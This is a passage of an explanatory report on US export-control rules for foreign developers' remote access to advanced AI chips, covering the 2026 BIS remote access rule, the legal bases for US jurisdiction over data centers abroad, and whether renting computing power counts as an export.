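# US rules on foreign developers' access to cloud computing for AI: jurisdiction, customer checks and training-run reports

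## Rented computing power and the US rules that govern it

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and to other countries under a US arms embargo. Companies in those countries can still use the chips by renting time on machines in a data center. For several years, US authorities did not restrict most of these rentals. Their approach changed on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), came into force. BIS is the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

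Under this regulation, the 2026 remote access rule for short, supplying advanced chips to a foreign data center requires a license if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to a covered company. A covered company is one with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country of Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. (Anyone who looks up the text will find "Super Intelligence" where most people write "artificial intelligence". An executive order swapped the terms, and the meaning is the same.)

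The Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report the largest AI training jobs those customers run. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS explicit authority over remote access, but the Senate had not voted on it as of that November.

### What a developer rents

An AI accelerator is a chip that multiplies and adds large tables of numbers very fast. Training and using a neural network both consist mostly of this arithmetic, which involves the network's parameters, the huge number of adjustable values that make it up. An accelerator can do many thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor can do only a few. Nvidia, a Californian company, makes the best-known accelerators and still calls them graphics processing units, or GPUs, because they were originally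 used to draw video games. Its H100 dates from 2022, and its B200, B300 and GB300 belong to the later Blackwell generation.

Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, usually in one place, with enough electricity and cooling to run them and a network fast enough for them to continually exchange partial results. Many developers rent all of this instead of buying it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the many leading developers that get almost all their computing power from cloud companies. A Chinese company that rents computing power is therefore doing the same thing as its American competitors.

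The industry calls rented computing power infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. The provider supplies processing, storage or networking, and the customer runs its own software on it. To train a model, the customer's engineers log in over the internet, install their training code, upload their data, start the job and copy the finished model back. The chips do not move, and US officials and lawyers speak of "remote access" when the user is in a different place from the chips. A chatbot subscription is different because the provider runs its own model and the customer gets only the answers.

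A developer with a big job reserves a whole cluster well in advance, sometimes before the building is finished. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) says that much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia will go to Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had agreed to pay $150 million for access to B300 chips in Indonesia but withdrew after the November rule came out. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) relayed the terms, which were about half the money up front, compared with a typical 15 percent.

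### Who stands between the chip and the user

In cloud computing, different firms often own the building, own the chips and know the customer. One company may own the data center and lease out only floor space, power and cooling, a business known as colocation. A provider puts its servers there and sells the computing power. A reseller may buy that power in bulk and sell it to its own customers. For example, a British provider could keep its servers in a Malaysian company's building and sell the capacity to a reseller in Singapore, whose customer is a developer in Shanghai. The Malaysian company may not know that the developer exists.

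That example is invented, but real ones are similar. Nscale, a British provider, runs a data center at Glomfjord in Norway. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes a loan agreement among Nscale's filings that covers 2,304 B200 chips there and lists the customer as Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., of Singapore. The *Financial Times* identified Spring as a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and reported that it brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales. The arrangement again involves four countries, though only two corporate groups. Neither the loan agreement nor the prospectus for Nscale's share listing mentions ByteDance, so someone reading the filings alone would have seen only a Singaporean customer.

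Several companies can also handle the chips before anyone rents them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, traced one batch from Nvidia to Aivres, a server builder, and then to an operator in Jakarta. The final user was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup working on AI for finance and health. Lawyers told the *Journal* that the whole arrangement was legal.

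### How large a training run is, and how fast a cluster is

A training run is the computation that sets or updates a model's parameters. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, each one a single addition or multiplication. For a language model there is a handy approximation:

total operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 comes from two passes over each token. The first runs the token through the model and takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The second works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and only that fraction counts. A model that uses one trillion parameters per token and trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

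That figure doesn't measure how long a run takes, which could be a month or ten years depending on the machines. BIS measures the machines separately, by total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs just under 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little under 16,000. A cluster's aggregate TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s.

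At peak, that cluster's 50,000 chips perform about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Real jobs fall well short of the peak. If the run sustains 40 percent of it, or 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, its 10²⁶ operations take about five million seconds, or two months. On 5,000 of the same chips, the run takes twenty months. The number of operations is the same in both cases, but the aggregate TPP differs by a factor of ten.

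The distinction matters when drafting a rule because the two measures require different information. Anyone with an inventory of a cluster's chips can calculate its aggregate TPP before any customer logs in. Counting the operations in a training run requires knowing what the customer is computing, for how long, and whether part of the same job is running on another provider's machines.

### The agency and its two statutes

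BIS works mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the act authorizes the president to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology under US jurisdiction, and the president has delegated that power to the Commerce Department and BIS. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. BIS writes and enforces the detailed rules, which are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

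The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows restrictions on dealings with foreign persons once the president has declared a national emergency, whether or not anything crosses a border. President Trump used it on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers, in the executive order *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (White House, 2021). The order relied on a national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity.

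BIS's two measures on rented servers have different legal bases. The 2024 cloud customer proposal, announced in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), relies on emergency powers under IEEPA, while the 2026 remote access rule amends the EAR. BIS has worked on both kinds of rule since 2022, when it took on an office that carries out IEEPA orders about information technology.

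### From buying to renting

On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed broad controls on advanced chips for China and on the equipment for making them. In a later notice revising the controls, BIS described their aim as limiting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". BIS is concerned about what the chips make possible, and in the 2026 rule it listed better weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation among the things that advanced AI models could support. The ban has never covered every chip, and which chips it covers has changed. By 2026 the Trump administration was willing to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a strong chip from the generation before Blackwell, and Tan described Beijing's response as lukewarm.

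In October 2023 BIS extended its license requirement to restricted chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by having chips shipped to a subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) pointed out that the wording did not expressly mention chips that belong to someone else and serve a Chinese customer over the internet. Companies concluded that they could still use restricted chips by renting them.

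Renting computing power is a good substitute for owning chips when training models, because a training job runs just as well far from the people who started it. A weapon that has to make decisions on a battlefield, by contrast, needs a chip on board, as Tan noted. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* described how Chinese developers came to train models abroad and run the finished ones at home, where the lighter work can be done on less advanced chips. Renting also looked lawful, unlike smuggling chips.

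Data centers were built to meet the demand. In Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, contracted capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to a count cited by Wallstreetcn. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. The National Law Review suggested that some of those chips had probably gone on to China illegally, but that there was little reason to take that risk while renting appeared to be allowed.

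The trade also extended beyond Southeast Asia and beyond startups. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese provider. It has since agreed to lease capacity at an Nscale site in Indonesia, with around 6,000 GB300 chips and completion due in early 2027, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*.

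In May 2025, BIS warned in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that some activities involving chips for AI training might need a license. In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, publicly accused Moonshot of training its models on a GB300 cluster in Thailand to get around the controls. By early November, Chinese companies expected tighter limits and were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad while they could, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. The rule came out about a week later.

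The table of main dates lists the rule's release as 16 November, the day BIS filed the text according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) dated its announcement 15 November.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 January 2021 | In Executive Order 13984, President Trump tells the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud providers. |
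| 30 October 2023 | In Executive Order 14110, President Biden tells the department to require records from cloud providers when foreign customers train certain large AI models. |
| 29 January 2024 | The Commerce Department issues the 2024 cloud customer proposal. |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS publishes its guidance on chips used to train AI models. |
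| 12 January 2026 | The House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases the 2026 remote access rule, in force from 19 November. |

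## What brings a foreign developer under US law

When a developer in Shanghai rents chips in Johor, the customer, the data center and often the provider are all outside the United States. US law can apply only if something else ties the rental to the United States. Under international law, a state may regulate people and events abroad only if it has a genuine connection to them, and states recognize a short list of such connections. In *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, Voetelink (2023) tests US export rules against this list.

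When a foreign developer rents computing power, five things may tie the rental to US law: the server's location, the provider's nationality, the chip's origin, the rental's effects on the United States or its security, and the contracts between the companies involved.

The US can make rules that it cannot directly enforce abroad. US officials cannot search a Malaysian data center without Malaysia's consent, but they can cut its operator off from future American chips. That gives the operator a strong reason to comply, even if it doubts the rule's legal basis.

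### The server and the provider

Location is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction. A country can regulate what happens on its territory, including an act that begins abroad if an essential part of it takes place at home. A training run that someone in Shanghai starts on servers in Virginia fits that description well, since all the computing happens in Virginia.

Nationality is nearly as secure a basis for jurisdiction. A state can make rules for its own citizens and companies anywhere in the world, but it is not always clear which companies are its own. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice determined a company's nationality by its place of incorporation and registered office. US regulations have often gone further and covered foreign-incorporated companies that Americans own or control. According to Voetelink, international law does not generally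 accept that extension.

A US cloud provider could run data centers in Malaysia itself or through a Malaysian subsidiary, and the choice affects how far US jurisdiction extends. If the US company signs the contracts and operates the machines, its nationality is enough for US law to apply. If the subsidiary does both, the US government can still regulate what the parent contributes, such as software and engineers. Other governments object when the US government gives orders directly to the subsidiary.

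### The chip

An item made in the United States stays under the EAR when it is reexported (shipped from one foreign country to another) or transferred within a foreign country. A foreign-made item also falls under the EAR if it contains more than a set share of controlled US components, typically 10 or 25 percent. For some sensitive components, there is no minimum share.

An advanced AI chip can fall outside both of these tests. Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, points out that the factories making the most advanced chips are in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and that a finished chip may contain no American component. It can go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States.

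BIS covers such chips with the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959 and now exists in several versions. The rule applies to a foreign-made item if specified US technology or software directly produced it, or if it came from a plant whose essential equipment was a product of such technology. Each version adds conditions on the type of product and its destination. The advanced chip version, from October 2022, covers chips above certain performance levels and originally applied to those bound for China. BIS extended it in October 2023 to chips sent anywhere in the world for a covered company, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) reported.

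Virtually all chip factories use some US technology, so the test of how a chip was made excludes very little. An enforcement case against the disk-drive maker Seagate, recounted in *Out of Control* (2026), a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, shows how long the chain can become. Machines made with controlled US technology went lawfully to Singapore, where Seagate used them to coat the surfaces of hard drives. The drives were ordinary goods that most buyers could have without a license. Seagate sold them to Huawei, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist known as the Entity List, and BIS treated the sale as a violation because of the machines. (The version of the rule for certain blacklisted companies covers almost any product. The one for advanced chips is much narrower in that respect.)

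In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend US jurisdiction from chips to the models trained on them. Its AI Diffusion Rule included a direct product rule for model weights, which are a model's trained parameters. BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the 2026 remote access rule removed the provision on weights.

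The US claim of jurisdiction over the chip itself, however, can last for the chip's whole working life. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed in a foreign data center can become subject to a new authorization requirement if the operator changes who uses them. This kind of jurisdiction is the most disputed, because by then a foreign company owns the chip and uses it in a foreign country.

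### Effects, threats and contracts

Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate foreign conduct that has direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effects within its borders. US courts developed the doctrine in antitrust cases, and a European court accepted a similar test for mergers in 1999. The doctrine remains controversial in other fields. A training run in Malaysia would be a difficult case, because any harm to the United States would depend on what people later did with the model.

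Small financial connections to the United States do little to bring a foreign developer under US law. US prosecutors charged Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, over dealings with Iran whose only US connection was that dollar payments cleared through American banks. Dodge argued that clearing a payment between foreigners is not a substantial effect in the United States. By the same reasoning, paying a Malaysian cloud provider in dollars would not bring a foreign developer's rental under US law.

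The protective principle lets a state regulate foreign conduct that threatens its security or another vital interest. Standard examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency. States accept the principle, but its limits are vague, and a government that defines its security broadly enough could use it to justify almost anything.

A US provider can require a foreign reseller, by contract, to follow US rules and to impose the same terms on its customers. If the reseller breaks the agreement, the provider can sue or cut off service. The 2026 remote access rule also requires exporters that ship covered items without a license to warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS approval. Receiving the warning does not mean the recipient has agreed to it. Even a signed promise mainly binds the companies that made it, and two companies probably cannot give the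 US government authority over one of them that it would otherwise lack.

### The Soviet pipeline dispute

Nearly all of these ties came up in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop Western companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Its regulations of 22 June covered US-made equipment already in foreign hands, foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and foreign products made with US technical data. A foreign company's promise in a contract to follow US export rules was enough to bring those products under the regulations. Some of the companies affected had signed their pipeline contracts before the restrictions existed.

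In its *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R.* (1982), the European Community called the regulations unlawful. It argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so a state cannot claim authority over people abroad merely because they hold its products. It cited a Hong Kong judgment reported in 1953 and an Antwerp judgment from 1966 as confirming that US jurisdiction over American goods ended once they were unloaded in another country. It also argued that a company's contract cannot waive its home state's right to object.

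A Dutch court soon refused to apply the embargo to a Dutch company, Sensor. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V.*, a French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect ground vibrations, from Sensor for delivery to the Soviet Union. Sensor, which had an American parent, cited the embargo as its reason for not delivering, but on 17 September 1982 the District Court at The Hague ordered it to deliver. The published law report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists nationality, the protective principle and the effects doctrine among the grounds at issue. The court found that none of them justified imposing the embargo on Sensor.

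That judgment was about who owned the company, not where the goods came from, so the Hong Kong and Antwerp rulings are closer precedents for a dispute about chips. But *Sensor* does show how such a dispute could reach a foreign court. A Chinese developer whose Malaysian provider cut it off to comply with US rules could sue for breach of contract, and a Malaysian judge would have to decide whether those rules were an excuse. (Some governments have also passed blocking statutes, which forbid compliance with another country's measures.)

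Reagan lifted the pipeline controls on 13 November 1982, after the United States and its allies reached an agreement on trade with the Soviet Union, but they never resolved the legal disagreement.

### Whether the chip controls are different

The pipeline regulations relied on the president's foreign policy powers, so the Community argued that the United States could hardly invoke the protective principle when it had not claimed that its security was at stake. BIS has justified its chip controls on national security grounds from the start. Voetelink suspects that BIS learned to do this from the 1982 dispute, and concludes that the protective principle can, in general, justify the direct product rules.

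Voetelink is less sure about AI, because developing it is very different from espionage or counterfeiting. He wants the United States to explain in more detail how each control protects its security. The best US argument is based on China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to put civilian technology to military use.

Dodge is more skeptical. He accepts the parts of the October 2022 controls that depend on US territory or on the nationality of American engineers, but doubts that the origin of a technology is a genuine connection. He does see an important difference from 1982, which is that Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had not protested against the chip rules when he wrote in 2023. This matters because customary international law develops partly from what states do and tolerate. Voetelink warns against reading too much into their silence.

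*Out of Control* suggests that international law would probably tolerate versions of the rule that control items the United States has specifically identified as dangerous, but that a version banning the sale of almost anything to a long list of companies is much harder to defend. It is especially critical of the Affiliates Rule, which would extend the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed companies. The Trump administration suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for Chinese concessions on rare earth exports, which makes the rule look more like a bargaining chip than a security measure.

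By that standard the 2026 remote access rule has a reasonable defense, because it covers specified advanced chips and BIS gives security reasons for it. But it is more intrusive than a ban on shipping chips to China, since it affects what a foreign company does with equipment it already has. In 1982 the Community described the protective principle as covering only acts that states with developed legal systems generally treat as crimes, and renting servers to a Chinese company is not generally a crime. The silence Dodge noted also does little to support the rule, because it came mostly from countries that make chips or chipmaking machines. Malaysia and Indonesia, which host the data centers, have different interests.

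### What US courts ask

A US court can uphold a statute that violates international law if Congress clearly intended that result. When deciding what Congress intended, the court starts by presuming that federal statutes apply only within the United States.

The modern test comes from three Supreme Court cases. *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) concerned an alleged fraud in the United States that affected share purchases abroad. The Court held that the securities law was about purchases and sales in the United States, so the location of the deception did not matter. *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out a two-step method. A court first looks for a clear sign that Congress meant the provision to cover foreign conduct. If there is none, the court identifies the provision's "focus", meaning what Congress was trying to regulate or protect, and asks whether the conduct relevant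 to that focus happened in the United States.

The third case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abitron Austria GmbH et al. v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023). Hetronic, an American maker of radio remote controls for construction equipment, accused a former distributor of selling products under its brand, mostly in Europe. A jury awarded Hetronic about $96 million for worldwide sales. The Court set the judgment aside because the trademark provisions covered only use of the brand in domestic commerce. Five justices required relevant conduct in the United States. The other four would have asked whether the sales were likely to confuse U.S. consumers, wherever the seller acted.

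Transnational Litigation Blog's *The New (Old) Presumption Against Extraterritoriality* (2023) criticized the majority for returning to an older test based on conduct alone. Under that test, a statute that does not clearly cover foreign conduct does not apply to it just because the conduct causes harm inside the United States. An agency therefore could not use a generally worded law against a training run in Malaysia just because the resulting model might harm Americans.

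### The reach of ECRA and IEEPA

ECRA easily passes the first step. As the U.S. Code's *Title 50* sets it out, the president's power over items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" extends to what foreigners do with them as well as what Americans do. The reexports and in-country transfers that it covers happen abroad by definition. (Whether renting out a chip's computing power counts as an export or transfer at all is a separate question.)

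The act gives much narrower power over what Americans do than over where items go. It covers the activities of US persons anywhere in the world, but only in connection with certain weapons, some nuclear and chemical facilities, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. A US provider's rental of servers in Malaysia to an ordinary commercial developer in China may well fall outside that list. If so, BIS would have to rely on its power over the chips.

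That makes the phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" very important. *Out of Control* argues that Congress used it to refer to jurisdiction the country already had, not to create more. Under the *Charming Betsy* canon, US courts read an ambiguous statute in a way that avoids violating international law. If a court applied the canon here, the old argument about whether goods have a nationality would become an argument about the limits of BIS's power under US law.

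A foreign company would probably struggle to win that argument. American judges usually defer to the government on national security, and a challenger would probably have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, mandatory prohibition. The federal appeals court in Washington has considered only one such challenge to an Entity List decision, and it read ECRA broadly, though only in a preliminary ruling.

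IEEPA's *Presidential authorities* section allows the president to regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, but only if the person dealing in it or the property itself is subject to US jurisdiction. The statute has no special category for items that were once American. This covers servers in Virginia and US companies operating abroad, but not a Singaporean company's machines in Malaysia. Dodge argues that an IEEPA measure is invalid under US law if the United States lacks jurisdiction under international law. IEEPA also makes it unlawful to cause someone else's violation, so a foreign reseller that tricked a US provider into breaking an order could face a claim, although jurisdiction over the reseller would still be in question.

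### Five rentals

The table applies the five ties to five situations. "Disputed" means the United States could assert the tie, but its basis in international law is contested.

| Rental | Server in the US | US provider | Chip | Effects or threat | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer, US provider, Virginia | Holds | Holds | Holds, but adds little | Not needed | Directly with the provider |
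| Chinese developer, same provider, Malaysia | Absent | Holds for the US company; disputed for a local subsidiary | Disputed | Disputed | Directly with the provider or its subsidiary |
| Chinese developer, Singapore-owned firm, Malaysia | Absent | Absent | Disputed | Disputed | Only if the firm has accepted US terms |
| French developer, US provider, Virginia | Holds | Holds | Holds, but adds little | Not needed | Directly with the provider |
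| US subsidiary of a Chinese parent | Depends on the site | Depends on the provider | Depends on the site | Not needed to regulate the subsidiary | Depends on the provider |

The two Virginia rentals have the same ties to the United States, so US authority over the servers is equally strong in both cases. A government might worry more about a Chinese developer than a French one, but that only affects whom it chooses to restrict. France can also make rules for its own developer while that developer uses American machines. Such overlaps are common, and even the Community, in its 1982 protest, accepted that some overlap between territorial and nationality jurisdiction is legitimate.

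When the Chinese developer moves from Virginia to the same provider's Malaysian data centers, the United States can no longer base jurisdiction on territory but can still base it on nationality, at least over the US company. IEEPA fits this case better than ECRA because it can apply to the provider as a US person, regardless of where the chips came from.

If the developer rents from the Singapore-owned firm instead, the United States also loses nationality as a basis for jurisdiction. It is left with the chip, a security argument and perhaps some contract terms. The 2026 remote access rule relies on the chip. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule applies to whoever holds the hardware or has charge of it, so it can bind a data center operator even if another company imported the chips.

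The US subsidiary is unusual because the developer is itself American. If it is incorporated in Delaware, it is a US company under the test in Barcelona Traction, even if a parent in Beijing owns every share. It is also a covered company, because that definition depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. The United States can therefore regulate the subsidiary wherever it rents computing. If it rents from the Singapore-owned firm in Malaysia, the United States still has authority over the subsidiary, but its authority over the firm depends on the chips.

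## Is renting a chip the same as exporting it?

Even where the United States has jurisdiction over a chip in Malaysia, BIS cannot regulate everything done with it. ECRA covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so BIS must connect a rental to one of those before it can require a license. BIS also has a separate, much narrower power over what Americans do. For years BIS told companies that renting out computing power was not an export, but it has since added so many qualifications that it is hard to tell how much of that guidance still applies.

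### The answer BIS gave in 2009

In October 2008, a company that sold computing over the internet asked BIS whether the EAR applied to its business. Its customers stored data or ran programs on its machines, and the company could not see what they were running. BIS (2009) replied that the service was not subject to the EAR. It reasoned that the EAR govern commodities, software and technology, and that a provider renting out computing power does not ship or transmit any of these to the customer.

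The argument fails if the provider sends the customer something. Sending software that the customer needs to connect is an export unless the software is publicly available, and so is sending unpublished manuals or technical instructions. A provider that relies on open-source tools and public documentation avoids both problems.

BIS also considered who exports the results of the computation when they leave the server. It ruled out the provider, unless the provider was acting as the customer's agent, because the customer gets the main benefit of sending the results abroad. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so a customer abroad could not be the exporter either. If a developer in Shanghai trains a model on a server in Virginia and copies it home, this reasoning seems to leave no exporter.

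BIS also concluded that the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. Nixon Peabody (2011), a law firm, complained that the agency's opinions on cloud computing covered only a few scenarios and put the burden of compliance on users. BIS kept to its view anyway in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which found no export of software when customers used a program on a provider's server without downloading it, even if the program was restricted encryption software and the customer was a foreign government.

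One part of the 2009 opinion is more helpful to BIS today. Some computers had gone abroad under License Exception APP, which allowed exporters to ship certain machines without a license as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or remotely. BIS said that this condition still applied when a cloud provider used such a machine to sell a service that the EAR did not cover. The condition did not apply to clouds where nobody could tell which machine a customer was using, but a developer that reserves a whole cluster would rarely be in that position. So even in 2009 BIS thought it could limit who used an exported machine, although it disclaimed power over the computing service itself.

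### Controls on what Americans support

The 2009 opinion also warned about section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts the activities of US persons. They need a license to perform a service that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Renting out servers is a service, so BIS said that the section applied to cloud providers even though their service was otherwise outside the EAR. Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, but a provider that cannot see its customers' work will seldom have such awareness.

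BIS widened the controls in January 2021 to cover support for military intelligence organizations in China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries. According to National Law Review's *New Restrictions on Military-Intelligence End Use and End User*, support includes performing any contract or service while knowing that it "may assist or benefit" such an organization, so the controls cover more than direct assistance. A US cloud company that knew its customer was the Chinese army's intelligence arm would need a license regardless of where the servers were or who made the chips. A Singaporean company would not need one under this control, though an American engineer working there might.

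In July 2024 BIS proposed to go further, using authority Congress gave it in 2022. According to Mondaq's *Significant New U.S. Person And Other Export Controls Proposed*, the new controls would apply to Americans supporting ordinary military customers in arms-embargoed countries, even for civilian purposes, and to those supporting companies that work for foreign intelligence services. Because the proposal was still about military, intelligence and security customers, it would not generally stop an American provider from renting servers to a commercial AI developer.

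### Controls on whom the chips are for

Section 744.23 of the EAR addresses the problem by regulating hardware. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, introduced the license requirement for advanced chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The wording did not mention rented chips, and companies took this as permission to rent.

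BIS addressed training directly in a May 2025 policy statement, which it called an update to its earlier advisory opinions. BIS (2025) warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help military intelligence and weapons programs in China and similar countries. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted that a license might be necessary when a company sells chips to a foreign cloud provider that will use them to train models for a Chinese customer, when a provider uses chips it already has for such training, or when an American supports the training in some other way.

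Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that the statement's license requirement depended on knowledge that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a model for a Chinese customer did not by itself trigger the requirement. A provider renting chips to a startup in Shanghai for a financial model could reasonably have concluded from the statement that it did not need a license.

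A year later, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. Companies had asked because the government had decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved part of the requirement to another section of the EAR. The guidance describes a license requirement for exports to companies headquartered in the restricted countries, wherever the companies themselves are located, and does not mention companies that only rent chips.

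BIS also reassured data centers that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" to stop using their chips if they otherwise complied with the EAR. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had not defined a bona fide operator. An operator with mostly Chinese customers could have taken the reassurance as permission to keep serving them, although BIS had not clearly permitted this.

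### The 50 percent test

Less than six months later, BIS said that the 2023 requirement had covered some rentals all along. According to WilmerHale, BIS states in its 2026 remote access rule that section 744.23 already applies when a covered company is a data center's only or main remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the total computing power. BIS added that companies in violation should report themselves to the agency through a voluntary self-disclosure.

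Unlike this older requirement, the new one in section 744.24 depends on the amount of computing power supplied and starts above 12 million aggregate TPP. The table shows how the two would apply to three invented data centers abroad, each a single site filled with H100 chips and serving one Chinese customer.

| H100s on site | Rented to the customer | Share of the site | Aggregate TPP rented | License under section 744.23, as BIS reads it | License under section 744.24 |
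|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 95 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | No | Yes |
| 600 | 500 | 83% | 7.9 million | Yes | No |

The last row shows that BIS's reading will continue to matter. A small data center could stay well below the new threshold and still need a license because one Chinese company uses most of its capacity.

BIS's reading could have serious consequences for past shipments. Lawyers told the *Wall Street Journal* that the arrangement giving INF Tech, the Shanghai startup, access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta was legal. But if INF Tech was the main user of that data center and the supplier knew it would be, the shipment needed a license under BIS's reading. US law generally allows the government five years to seek a civil penalty, so every shipment since November 2023 is still within that limit.

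In a sarcastic National Law Review article (2026), lawyers call this retroactive. BIS would presumably answer that it is only explaining what the words always meant. That distinction matters legally, but it is little comfort to a company that acted openly and on legal advice.

BIS's reading makes some sense. If a supplier fills a building with chips because one Chinese company has agreed to rent them all, it is natural to say that the chips are for that company. But nothing in the phrase "for an entity" implies a threshold of half a data center's computing power, and a company could hardly have inferred that threshold in 2023.

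BIS's own record also weakens its position. If most large rentals to Chinese developers already needed a license, it is odd that the agency's 2025 policy statement on training was limited to weapons and military intelligence. The two can be reconciled, since the statement also covered customers using less than half of a data center, but BIS did not mention a 50 percent test at the time. In the 2026 rule, BIS called section 744.24 a "logical extension" of existing controls, which at least implies that those controls did not already cover everything in the new section.

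Several law firms describe the earlier legal position in ways that are hard to reconcile with BIS's account. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls had not barred data centers from providing remote access to places where the chips themselves would need a license. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as closing a gap. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". These firms advise the companies that would pay the penalties, so they have a reason to prefer the narrower reading. But their accounts are evidence of how the industry understood the law, which matters if a court has to decide whether companies had fair warning.

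### Is a new customer a transfer?

BIS has its strongest claim to jurisdiction when someone sells chips to a foreign data center. The chips cross a border, so the sale involves an export or reexport under any definition. BIS is asking what the buyer will do with them, a kind of question it has asked for decades. An exporter may need a license to send ordinary equipment to a missile factory, for example, and nobody thinks this requirement regulates the factory's services.

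The harder case is a change of use after export, as when a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and rents them a year later to a developer in Shanghai. The chips have not moved or changed owners, but BIS treats the rental as an in-country transfer because their end use has gone from permitted to prohibited. The definition of an in-country transfer supports this reading because it does not require a sale or movement.

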